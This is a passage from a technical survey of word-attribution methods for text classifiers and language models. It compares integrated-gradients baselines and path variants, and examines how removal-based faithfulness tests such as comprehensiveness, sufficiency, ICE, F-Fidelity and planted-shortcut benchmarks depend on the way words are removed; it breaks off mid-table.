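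Single-word effects may be hard to measure reliably in large models, whatever the replacement. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares deletion scores across pairs of language models and finds median agreement of 0.451 for whole sentences but only 0.168 for single words. The models may use individual words differently, or the effects may be too small to measure reliably. In either case, a comparison of removal methods on one large model might not hold for another. None of these newer experiments repeats the comparison between plain deletion and input marginalization on a large generative model, so the evidence against input marginalization still comes from small classifiers.

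### Is a near-zero score for a predictable word an error?

Pham and colleagues call the near-zero scores a major theoretical flaw. Harbecke (2021) defends them in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. He writes that OLM measures the additional information a word gives the classifier. If the context already makes the word almost certain, the word adds almost no information.

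Both are right about different questions. Suppose a classifier labels the balloon text by checking only for the word "hot". An engineer who wants to find this rule needs a high score for "hot", so OLM's limit of 0.0003 is an error for that purpose. But a score near zero is correct for someone who asks how much the expected verdict would change if a smudge covered "hot", because any reader could fill in the word. The same disagreement arose over a feature and its copy, where conditional leave-one-out gave both a score of zero.

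Most readers of a highlighted text probably want to know what the classifier used, so Pham and colleagues' criticism matters more for them. The defence also requires that BERT's predictions match the texts the classifier receives. Harbecke tested this with a classifier that judges whether sentences are grammatical. BERT nearly always suggests words that make a sentence grammatical, so it can repair "The person confessed responsible" by replacing "confessed" with "was", but it rarely breaks a correct sentence. The average word score was 0.275 in ungrammatical sentences and 0.038 in grammatical ones. In "This teacher is a genius", no word scored above 0.056. OLM can therefore show what is wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, but it gives little information about why the classifier accepts a grammatical one.

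Even a word that is hard to predict can receive a surprising score. The classifier gave "good film, but very glum" a 98% chance of being positive, and OLM counted "glum" as evidence for the positive classification. In 26 of 100 draws, BERT had replaced "glum" with "bad", and the classifier rated that version almost certainly negative. The score means that the classifier rates the review as more positive with "glum" than with BERT's replacements on average, not that it treats "glum" as a compliment.

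Leaving the original word out of the average would remove the limit and leave only f(x) − m. Pham and colleagues reject this because the remaining words would have a total probability of about zero and produce implausible text. That is true of "hot", whose alternatives have a total probability of 0.0003, but less clearly true of words that BERT predicts with a probability of 0.8. Reporting p and f(x) − m separately would let a reader tell a word the classifier ignores from one that BERT can guess.

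Removing a whole phrase also helps because BERT can't use one original word to predict the other. When "stepping" and "stone" are both hidden, the phrase can receive a score that neither word could receive alone. Kim and colleagues show how to average over two missing words together, by multiplying BERT's probability for one word by its probability for the other given the first. Pham and colleagues also suggest that input marginalization may be more useful for phrases, though they did not test this.

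## How does the baseline affect integrated gradients on text?

The removal operators described so far replace or delete a word in one step. Integrated gradients, a widely used method for neural networks, instead changes the whole input gradually from a fixed baseline to the real text. The scores therefore depend on the baseline and on how the model behaves at every point between it and the text.

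### From the baseline to the input

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly, so it can miss an important feature if the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

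Integrated gradients (IG) solves this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

IG(i) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

The integral runs from α = 0, the baseline, to α = 1, the input. A feature's score is its distance from the baseline multiplied by its average gradient along the line. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

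The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), as Shapley values with a fixed baseline do. For IG, this property is called completeness. In practice, the analyst approximates the integral by adding up gradients computed at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually give a result within 5% of the integral, and they advise using more if the scores don't add up to f(x) − f(b).

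The model f = x1·x2 shows how much the baseline matters. The input is (1, 1), and the gradient with respect to each variable is the other variable.

| Baseline | f(baseline) | Distances from baseline | Average gradients | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 2 and 1 | 1/2 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

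With the baseline (0, 1), x2 scores zero because it is already at its baseline value, even though doubling x2 would double the output. In every model, a coordinate that equals its baseline scores zero, because the formula multiplies its average gradient by its distance from the baseline, which is zero. With the baseline (−1, 0), x2 differs from its baseline but scores zero again, because its gradient is x1, which runs from −1 to 1 along the line and averages zero.

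All three baselines have an output of 0, so the scores add up to 1 in every row. Sundararajan and colleagues give the common advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores divide the output itself rather than a difference between two outputs. This advice is of limited use because, as the table shows, several baselines can meet the condition and still give different scores. The researchers recognise that the condition isn't sufficient. For example, a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture of a microscope can make the output for "elephant" zero, but the picture still shows a microscope. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, like a black image.

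For this product, Shapley values with the same fixed baselines would equal the IG scores. The two methods can give different scores for other functions. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). The first number is always the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so IG gives it all the credit. The Shapley value gives each number 1/2, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

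### Why use an embedding of zeros?

For text, integrated gradients scores each number in a token's embedding, and analysts usually add up these scores to get one score for the token. The path from the baseline to the input passes through embeddings that generally don't belong to any token, so the gradients there measure the model's response to inputs that no text could produce. With an all-zero baseline, for example, the halfway point for "The film was not good" is five embeddings at half their normal size.

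Sundararajan and colleagues admit that an all-zero embedding isn't a valid input for a text model either. They justify using it on the grounds that unimportant words tend to end up with small embeddings after training, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. With this baseline, their scores for a question classifier linked "how many" to numeric answers and showed that "charles" was an unwanted trigger for yes-or-no answers. These results are plausible, but the paper doesn't compare them with results from another text baseline. The justification also concerns unimportant words, such as "the" in a film review, rather than unknown words. An unknown word could be an important one, so a reader has to consider every word it might be.

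Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects to a baseline of zeros because it could lie close to the embedding of a word with a specific meaning. He makes the same objection to padding tokens, whose embeddings the model never learns to use, and proposes the [MASK] token instead. He argues that the embedding of [MASK] should ideally be as close to one word as to any other, because models such as BERT learn to fill in any word at a [MASK]. He bases this argument on how the models learn rather than on measured distances between embeddings.

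Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, support [MASK] with the near-zero criterion. They measured a model's output for texts that consisted entirely of one placeholder:

| Placeholder | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

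At 100 tokens, [MASK] meets the criterion and padding clearly doesn't. For a single token, the two are almost equally far from zero, so the advantage of [MASK] depends on text length.

An output near zero is also neutral only on some scales. For a sentiment classifier, log odds of zero mean that positive and negative are equally likely, but a *probability* of zero for positive means that the review is certainly negative according to the model. When explaining probabilities, a neutral baseline is therefore one with an output near 0.5, and the scores will add up only to the difference between the prediction and that output.

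### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard also objects to moving all the words at once, because the mixture of half-formed words could amount to a sentence with a different meaning. His method, Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG), keeps every other word in place and moves only one word from [MASK] to its real embedding. It then repeats this for the next word. Completeness now applies to each word separately:

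sum of word i's coordinate scores = f(x) − f(x with word i masked)

The right-hand side is the leave-one-out score with a [MASK] token. In the earlier example, "The film was not good", masking "not" raised the probability of a positive verdict from 0.10 to 0.60, so the attributions for the coordinates of "not" must add up to −0.50. The gradients along the path determine only how this total is divided among the coordinates, and summing the attributions discards that division.

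SIG finally divides all the word scores by a common factor, which doesn't change their order. Apart from numerical error, it therefore ranks words exactly as leave-one-out does, which masks each word in turn. Leave-one-out takes one run of the model per word and no gradients, while SIG takes 10 to 50 gradient calculations per word in Enguehard's experiments. SIG took about five days to run with BERT on 2,000 IMDB film reviews. Enguehard compares SIG with five gradient-based methods but not with leave-one-out.

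One measure in the experiments was *comprehensiveness*, which is how far the model's prediction falls after the researcher hides the 20% of words with the highest scores. The table gives the comprehensiveness results for film reviews from SST-2; higher values are better. Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG), a 2021 method by Sanyal and Ren, replaces the straight line with a path near real words.

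| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| IG | [MASK] | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| DIG | padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| DIG | [MASK] | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| SIG | padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| SIG | [MASK] | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

For ordinary IG, changing the baseline mattered more than changing the path. DIG beat IG on all three models with padding as the baseline, but lost on all three with [MASK]. The same reversal occurred on the other two film-review data sets. A researcher who tested only padding would have concluded that IG's straight-line path was the problem.

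The choice of baseline hardly affected SIG on SST-2, and with [MASK] SIG had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations of model and data set. Enguehard takes this success as evidence that the sentences along the path should keep their original meaning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the path doesn't affect SIG's word scores. The comprehensiveness test hides words and measures the change in the output, as a leave-one-out score does. This overlap resembles the bias that Pham and colleagues found when a test removed words in the same way as the method being tested.

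Because SIG treats words separately, their scores don't add up to the difference between the model's output on the full text and its output on a fully masked one. With BERT on SST-2, the mismatch was 4.82 for SIG and 0.30 for IG with the same number of steps. Enguehard's example also doesn't support the claim that SIG can give different scores to two identical words in a model that ignores word order. If both words are "good", the two masked versions are "[MASK] good" and "good [MASK]". A model that ignores order gives them the same output, so the two words receive equal scores.

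### Paths through real words

DIG addresses a different weakness of the straight line: its points can lie far from the embedding of any real word. Sinha Roy and Kundu object that DIG's own path can wander far from both the baseline and the word, with uneven gaps between its points. Their variant, UDIG, builds the path as follows:

1. Place evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the word's embedding.
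2. Find the vocabulary words closest to each point.
3. Choose the one that needs the least adjustment to lie between the baseline and the word in every coordinate.
4. Adjust the coordinates that lie outside that range.

Suppose the baseline is (0, 0), the word's embedding is (4, 2) and the point halfway between them is (2, 1). The closest real word might be at (2.5, −0.5). Its first coordinate is between 0 and 4, but its second isn't between 0 and 2, so UDIG moves the second coordinate into that range. The resulting point is near a real word but isn't its embedding, so UDIG reduces the problem of meaningless points without removing it. Each point also stands for a single word, and a sequence of real words can still make a nonsensical sentence.

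Bending the path changes the scores even if the baseline stays the same. In the product example with the baseline (0, 0), the straight line gives 1/2 and 1/2. A path that goes first to (0.8, 0.2) and then to (1, 1) gives 0.2 and 0.8, because most of the rise in x2 happens when x1 is already large. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines, so a path that detours through real words loses this guarantee.

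In Sinha Roy and Kundu's tests on SST-2, UDIG raised comprehensiveness for DistilBERT to 0.389, from 0.248 for IG and 0.301 for DIG. For BERT, UDIG and DIG both scored 0.293, and IG scored 0.237. The gains over IG were small on questions about a passage of text, with 0.742 against 0.732 for the start of the answer and 0.751 against 0.738 for its end. UDIG took six times as long as IG when both used 30 steps. On another set of film reviews, UDIG still did better than IG when it used 10 steps and IG used 60, so that both took the same time.

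These gains are hard to credit to the path, because UDIG used [MASK] and DIG used padding. The IG scores nearly match Enguehard's padding results, which suggests that IG used padding too. In Enguehard's tests, ordinary IG with [MASK] reached 0.445 for DistilBERT and 0.345 for BERT, both higher than UDIG. It also scored higher than UDIG on the other two film-review data sets. This comparison is indirect, because the papers used different numbers of steps and some different samples, but it suggests that [MASK] accounts for much of UDIG's improvement and that a straight line from [MASK] might have done better still.

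An analyst also can't assume that UDIG's scores for a sentence add up to the change in the model's output, as they should. The median error in the total was 15% to 31%, depending on the model and data set, compared with 30% to 110% for DIG. Both ranges are well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues reached with a straight-line path.

### When [MASK] does worst

The advantage of [MASK] did not carry over to a different kind of text model. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) apply integrated gradients to BERTAgent, a RoBERTa-based model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. The score can be positive or negative, so zero is a natural neutral point.

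They compared four baselines: zeros, [MASK], padding, and the mean embedding of the vocabulary. Using the mean is the text equivalent of filling a table column with its average, and like the zero vector, the mean usually isn't the embedding of any word. In every baseline, the tokens marking the start and end of the text and any existing padding kept their own embeddings, so they always scored zero, as intended.

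On tweets, film reviews and stories about verbal abuse, the choice of baseline made little difference to comprehensiveness or to *sufficiency*, which measures how much the output changes when only the highest-scoring words remain. [MASK] was consistently the worst on both measures, by a small but statistically significant margin. Zeros, padding and the mean did about equally well. However, [MASK] had the smallest numerical error in its total, with zeros close behind.

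Aghababaei and colleagues chose an all-zero baseline, mainly because it gave the output closest to zero at every text length except 10 to 20 tokens, where the padding and mean baselines came closer. SIG, which they also ran with an all-zero baseline, improved on IG only in comprehensiveness for texts of up to ten tokens. SIG took 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for IG.

These results contradict Enguehard's, although both experiments included a model based on RoBERTa. The models had learned different tasks, and the researchers may have hidden words differently in their tests. The results count against the idea that [MASK] must be a better baseline just because the original model learned to fill it in, but they don't show that zeros are better for text in general. To tell which baseline identifies the words a model relies on, researchers would need a test with a known answer,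 such as a shortcut they planted in the training data.

### Baselines for generative models

For generative models without a [MASK] token, Enguehard suggests padding, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or zeros, but neither paper tests these suggestions.

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) found a problem with using an all-zero baseline. They examined a prompt after which a Llama model assigns some probability to the word "liberal" as a description of a person. The gradient at the real input identified "Columbia" as the most influential token, but IG with the all-zero baseline gave large scores to the tokens at the start of the prompt.

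To find out why, Liu and colleagues looked at the gradients at different points along the path. Near the baseline, at about α = 0.01, the gradients were very large and almost entirely on the earliest tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, early positions that receive a lot of attention regardless of what they contain. Farther along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The pattern looked sensible only near the real input. The large gradients near the baseline dominated the average, so the scores mostly reflected how Llama responds to an almost empty input.

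This diagnosis rests on one example, and Liu and colleagues say only that the effect *likely* explains IG's weaker results in their larger experiment, which used 1,000 story passages and 1,000 translations from German. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how much the probability of the correct next token fell. One method they compared with IG multiplies each embedding by its gradient at the real input. It resembles IG with an all-zero baseline but uses the gradient only at the end of the path, so comparing the two shows what the rest of the path contributes. Larger numbers in the table mean a larger fall, and IG comes first in each pair.

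| Model | Stories | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.19 and 1.28 | 1.04 and 1.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.69 and 1.12 | 0.61 and 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 and 1.72 | 1.36 and 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 and 1.39 | 1.12 and 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 and 1.56 | 0.87 and 1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 and 1.70 | 1.34 and 1.17 |

The path made the ranking much worse for the larger Llama model and the smaller Gemma model, made little difference for Qwen, and improved the ranking for the larger Gemma model on translation. When Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with padding instead of zeros, there was almost no difference between the methods for either Gemma model, including on translation, but the ranking was still better without the path for both Llama models. The evidence that a path from zeros worsens the ranking is therefore fairly good for Llama and weak for the other models.

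Two details complicate the link to attention sinks. The benchmark used 20 points starting at α = 0.05, so it didn't sample the region around 0.01, where distortion was strongest in the example. Liu and colleagues also scored each token by the length of its vector of coordinate scores instead of their sum. If two coordinates score +3 and −3, their sum is 0 but the length is about 4.2. Effects that would cancel in an ordinary IG score can therefore make a token look important here, and the usual sum might show less of the distortion.

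### A learned absence

Another solution is to train the generative model on inputs that contain a placeholder. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion language model from Guide Labs. It is trained to restore tokens hidden behind [MASK], and the share of hidden tokens varies from none to all. Madsen and colleagues argue that [MASK] therefore becomes a learned sign for "no information at this position", and that inputs with masked tokens resemble the model's training data.

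They consider an attribution faithful only if the model's training included the kind of altered input that the score relies on. Ordinary autoregressive models, which predict each token from the preceding ones, don't usually meet this condition because their training rarely includes gaps. This argument is based on the training objective. Training on masked inputs makes strange outputs on them less likely, but only a comparison of baselines on the same model could show how much the scores improve.

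The argument is stronger for Steerling-8B than for the classifiers in Enguehard's tests. With a [MASK] baseline, IG starts from a text in which every word is masked. Steerling-8B's training includes such texts, whereas BERT's pretraining masks only a small share of the words and its fine-tuning on sentiment usually masks none. This may also partly explain why [MASK] can be a poor baseline for a model like BERTAgent.

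Using a baseline that is learned to represent a missing word moves the scores towards conditional removal, as does training a classifier on incomplete texts. Words that are predictable from their context, such as "stepping" before "stone", would then tend to score close to zero even if the model relied on them.

For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the change in the output's logit when [MASK] replaces the token. Both inputs in this leave-one-out comparison are of a kind the model was trained on. Integrated gradients would also need gradients at points between those inputs. Masked training presents each position as either a real token or [MASK], never a mixture, so even this model was not trained on those points.

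## Can faithfulness tests show which removal is right?

Researchers usually test the faithfulness of an attribution by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how the output changes. This requires choosing a removal operator, so the test depends on the choice it is meant to evaluate. Pham and colleagues found that each version of their Deletion test favoured scores computed with the operator it used.

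### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which the experiments on integrated gradients also used. They come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of text data sets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. In the version used by Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, the researcher ranks the L words of a text by score and calculates

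comprehensiveness = [1 / (L + 1)] · Σ [f(x) − f(x without the top l words)]

sufficiency = [1 / (L + 1)] · Σ [f(x) − f(only the top l words)]

where f is the probability of the predicted class and l runs from 0 to L. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because removing its top words lowers the output, and low sufficiency, because its top words alone almost preserve the output. Other versions, including Enguehard's, use only a fixed share of the words.

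Both measures are averages over values of v(S), which is also used to compute the scores. In the earlier "not good" example, the probability of a negative verdict was 0.9 for the full text, 0.6 for "not", 0.1 for "good" and 0.5 for the empty text. If "not" ranks first, comprehensiveness is (0 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.40 and sufficiency is (0.4 + 0.3 + 0) / 3 = 0.23. If "good" ranks first, the two numbers swap, so ranking "not" first is better on both measures. A removal operator that gave 0.1 for "not" and 0.6 for "good" would make ranking "good" first better.

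Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts such a measure doesn't search directly for the ranking that maximises it. They prove that leave-one-out scores are optimal for two simpler tests. The first checks how well the scores' ranking agrees with the effects of deleting each word alone, which are the leave-one-out scores themselves. The second checks whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class. The second result holds for two classes but can fail for three. Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.60. Deleting one word lowers it to 0.40 and leaves the other two classes at 0.30 each, while deleting another lowers it to 0.45 and raises a rival to 0.50. Leave-one-out ranks the first word higher, but only deleting the second changes the prediction.

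Zhou and Shah built rankings for comprehensiveness and sufficiency one word at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. The table shows their results for a RoBERTa classifier on short film reviews, with words deleted outright.

| Scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
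| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Leave-one-out used the same removal operator as the test but did worse than LIME and SHAP. It removes one word at a time, with all the others present, whereas the test deletes many words together. Sharing an operator with the test therefore helps a method but doesn't guarantee that it will outperform the others.

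Zhou and Shah recommend using the search itself as an explanation method, and report that it also did well on other tests. That is reasonable for someone who accepts the measure as a definition of importance, but the definition then includes the way features are deleted, and they leave open which deletion operator is best. A high score is informative only to the extent that there are good reasons to accept the test. Zhou and Shah point out that a researcher can construct a test that any given method wins, for instance by measuring the distance from that method's own scores.

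Removal tests are still common for large language models. Shilpika and colleagues compute their scores by averaging over plausible replacements for a token, but one of the four tests they ran on six models was a Deletion test.

### Two operators and a random comparison

In the table above, even a random ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.218, because deleting almost any words lowers the output. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each explanation with random sets of words of the same size. ICE stands for Intervention-Consistent Explanation. It keeps the highest-scoring 20% of the tokens, applies a removal operator to the rest, and calculates

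retention = [s(kept words) − s(empty)] / [s(x) − s(empty)]

where s is the model's score for its prediction and s(empty) is the score when the prompt contains no text to classify. A retention of 1 means that the kept words preserve the whole prediction, and 0 means that they do no better than an empty text. The researcher repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near-random from 50% to 55%, and anti-faithful below 50%.

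They remove tokens either by deletion, which leaves a shorter text, or by "retrieval infill", which fills the gaps with tokens from other texts in the data set. Infill resembles marginal removal, except that it filters out tokens that would reveal a label.

The worked example is the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", for which the explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". The score is 0.78 for the full review and 0.50 for an empty one.

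| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

Retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79, with deletion and 0.11 / 0.28, or 0.39, with infill, half as much for the same explanation. The win rate falls less because the strange replacement words also worsen the results for the random sets. Basu and Chakraborty describe the infill result as weakly faithful, although 68% counts as faithful under their own thresholds.

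The retention formula can mislead when the model gives a higher score to an empty text than to the real one. If s(x) is 0.55 and s(empty) is 0.60, the denominator is negative. A set of words that scores 0.58 then has a retention of 0.4, and a worse set that scores 0.50 has a retention of 2.

In their main experiment, Basu and Chakraborty tested scores from attention weights and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 500 texts for each of four English tasks: short film reviews, long film reviews, news topics, and the inference task e-SNLI.

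The gap between operators was largest for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, where the attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. The win rate of the gradient scores hardly changed, at 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with infill. A researcher who used deletion would have found the two kinds of scores about equally good, while one who used infill would have rejected the attention scores as worse than random.

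On long film reviews, the gap for Llama-3.2 went the other way, with a win rate of 71.3% for deletion and 91.8% for infill. Basu and Chakraborty say this is probably because deleting most of a long review severely degrades the text, while infill preserves its length. Text length isn't the whole explanation, since infill gave the higher win rate for only four of the seven models on this task.

Changing the operator moved the attention scores across the 55% line in five of the 28 combinations of model and task. The median gap on short texts was only 1.7 percentage points. Basu and Chakraborty are right that the result depends on the operator, but in most of their settings the dependence was small. However, a researcher who runs only one operator can't tell whether a particular setting is one of the exceptions.

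With deletion, the explanations did worse than random words in 18 of 56 settings. Fourteen of the 18 used gradient scores, which often rank function words at the start of a sentence highest. For the "gorgeous" review, Llama-3.1's gradient scores selected "a" and did worse than every random set. Some of the other cases are weaker evidence, because half of the 18 win rates are between 45% and 50%, and the paper's confidence intervals for other settings extend up to 5.5 points on either side.

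### What agreement between operators can prove

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two operators and treating agreement between them as strong evidence of faithfulness. But infill doesn't produce natural text either. "Gorgeous a seductive an" is as unlike a film review as "gorgeous seductive". Both operators could lead a model to react to isolated sentiment words in a way that it wouldn't in a complete sentence, in which case their agreement would reflect a shared artefact.

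Agreement also depends on which operators the researcher includes. On short reviews with GPT-2, attention scores had win rates of about 13% when words were replaced with an unknown-word or padding token, compared with 59.8% when words were deleted. Basu and Chakraborty consider the model's outputs on masked text degenerate and leave these replacement operators out for generative models. This is sensible for a model never trained with placeholders, but it requires the researcher to judge which operators are valid before the test begins.

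To support their recommendation, they examined cases where they thought they knew the correct verdict. Both operators rejected four explanations that selected uninformative words instead of the sentiment words, and both accepted two explanations with very high win rates. The two accepted cases provide little independent support, because the evidence that those explanations were faithful was mostly that they had done well on this kind of test.

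### Controlling how much the test removes

A test can also give an unfair advantage to scores that are large on average. This happens in "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove words at random according to their scores. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) includes them because removing the top words outright may create out-of-distribution inputs. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept in the sufficiency version and an 80% chance of being removed in the comprehensiveness version.

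Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that with models that generate text from left to right, a method can do well on these tests just because it keeps more words. On long film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept an average of 80 words in the sufficiency test, while Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation, kept 8. As a result, random scores had the second-best sufficiency result of eight methods.

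Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, which they choose so that the average score equals a target π:

average of (score)^α = π

If four words have scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, the test keeps one word on average. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which raises the average to 1.8 words without changing how the words rank. After this adjustment, every method keeps the same expected number of words. The researcher repeats the test with targets from 5% to 95% of the words.

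The test replaces each removed word's embedding with a vector of zeros, then measures the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after removal. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. Comprehensiveness is this distance divided by the distance for an all-zero input. Sufficiency is 1 minus this ratio, with negative results set to zero. Higher is better for both, although lower is better under the standard definition of sufficiency.

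With this control, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but no method was clearly best. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other, so the control did not make every method look informative.

Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models (0.919 against 0.887 and 0.520 against 0.517). The larger lead depends on one data set of yes-or-no questions, where the results exceeded 2 because removing words changed the output more than zeroing the whole input did. Without that data set, Grad-ELLM would average 0.55 and fall behind plain attention and Value Zeroing, both at about 0.57. Huang and Chan also used results on these same measures to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each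 model and data set.

The method controls how much text the test removes, but not what replaces it. The test turns every removed word into a vector of zeros, so the circularity remains for methods that also use zeros. For a separate test that removes words in order of score, Huang and Chan suggest that Value Zeroing should in theory set the upper limit, at least if the test records changes in probability, because Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing directly. That claim is too strong for a test that removes many words, as the leave-one-out result in Zhou and Shah's experiment shows.

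They also tried freezing the attention weights at their values for the original text, so that the model can't shift its attention to other words when one is removed. Grad-ELLM then no longer ranked first on comprehensiveness for one of the two models. Even when removed words are always replaced with zeros, the ranking of methods can depend on whether the attention weights can change.

### Fine-tuning the model for the test

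Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, instead make the altered inputs more familiar to the model by fine-tuning a copy of it on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β of each input. The ROAR test retrains the model on inputs without the words that an explanation selected, and the pattern of gaps can itself reveal the class. Random gaps avoid this leak, and one fine-tuned copy works for all the methods being compared.

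The test then removes a random part of the explanation and never more than the copy saw missing during fine-tuning. If the input has n words and the explanation s words, the share of the explanation to remove is

min(α, β·n / s)

where α is the share the researcher wanted to remove. (This α is unrelated to the power in the previous test.) For a text of 100 words and an explanation of 40, an α of 0.5 would remove 20 words. With β = 0.1, the test removes only 10.

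To check the test, Zheng and colleagues take an explanation from an established method and replace increasing portions of it with random noise. The noisier versions should rank lower. On one set of images, the ordinary removal test ranked GradCAM explanations almost backwards, with a correlation of +0.81, where −1 is a perfect ranking. F-Fidelity reached −0.60. On two text data sets with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, the ordinary test already ranked the versions almost perfectly, so fine-tuning could improve little.

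Adding more noise to an attribution should make it worse, so we know how the noisy versions should rank, but we still don't know what the correct attribution is. A test that detects noise in integrated gradients might still not show whether integrated gradients or LIME is closer to what the model uses, since neither is a degraded copy of the other.

Basu and Chakraborty object that F-Fidelity tests whether an explanation would be faithful if the model could handle incomplete inputs, while an auditor wants to know whether it is faithful to the deployed model. The fine-tuning also uses the correct labels, which moves the test towards conditional removal, as Counterfactual Training does. A method can then score lower for highlighting a predictable word even if the original model relied on it.

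### Planting a decisive word

Human labels can't show which test to believe, because the model may have relied on words that people didn't mark. Sarpong and Commey note that methods that do well on removal tests often fail to find the words people marked in *ERASER*. On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with human labels, although their samples were too small to rule out a weak correlation.

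A researcher can do without human labels by deciding in advance what the model will use. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) insert artificial tokens into part of a data set and let these tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, "#0" means that the label is 0 and "#1" that it is 1. In the second, these tokens determine the label only if another special token is present. In the third, the label depends on the order of "#0" and "#1". The modified data sets are 20% larger than the originals.

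To confirm that the model had learned the shortcut, Bastings and colleagues used a test set in which every text contains it. A model trained on the modified data was right at least 99.7% of the time, while a model trained on the original data was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. They then measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that appear at the top of a method's ranking. With one planted token, precision is how often that token ranks first.

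The table shows precision on short film reviews for an LSTM and BERT. "In context" means the version in which the label token determines the label only if a second token is also present.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | BERT, single token | BERT, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
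| Integrated gradients from zeros | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| LIME with unknown-word token | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

No method's results carried over reliably between models or between shortcuts. Gradient times input found the single token every time for the LSTM but less than a third of the time for BERT. The best method for BERT was the length of the gradient at the real input, which requires no baseline and removes no features. That measure came last among the real methods in Zhou and Shah's removal test. Their test used RoBERTa and ordinary reviews, so the results don't strictly conflict, but a researcher who relied on it would probably have discarded the best method for finding BERT's shortcuts.

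The protocol also provides a known answer, which the dispute over baselines for integrated gradients lacked. The next table gives the precision for a single planted token in BERT, with a baseline of zeros, [MASK] or padding. The scores explain either the logit or the probability.

| Data set | Output explained | Zeros | [MASK] | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
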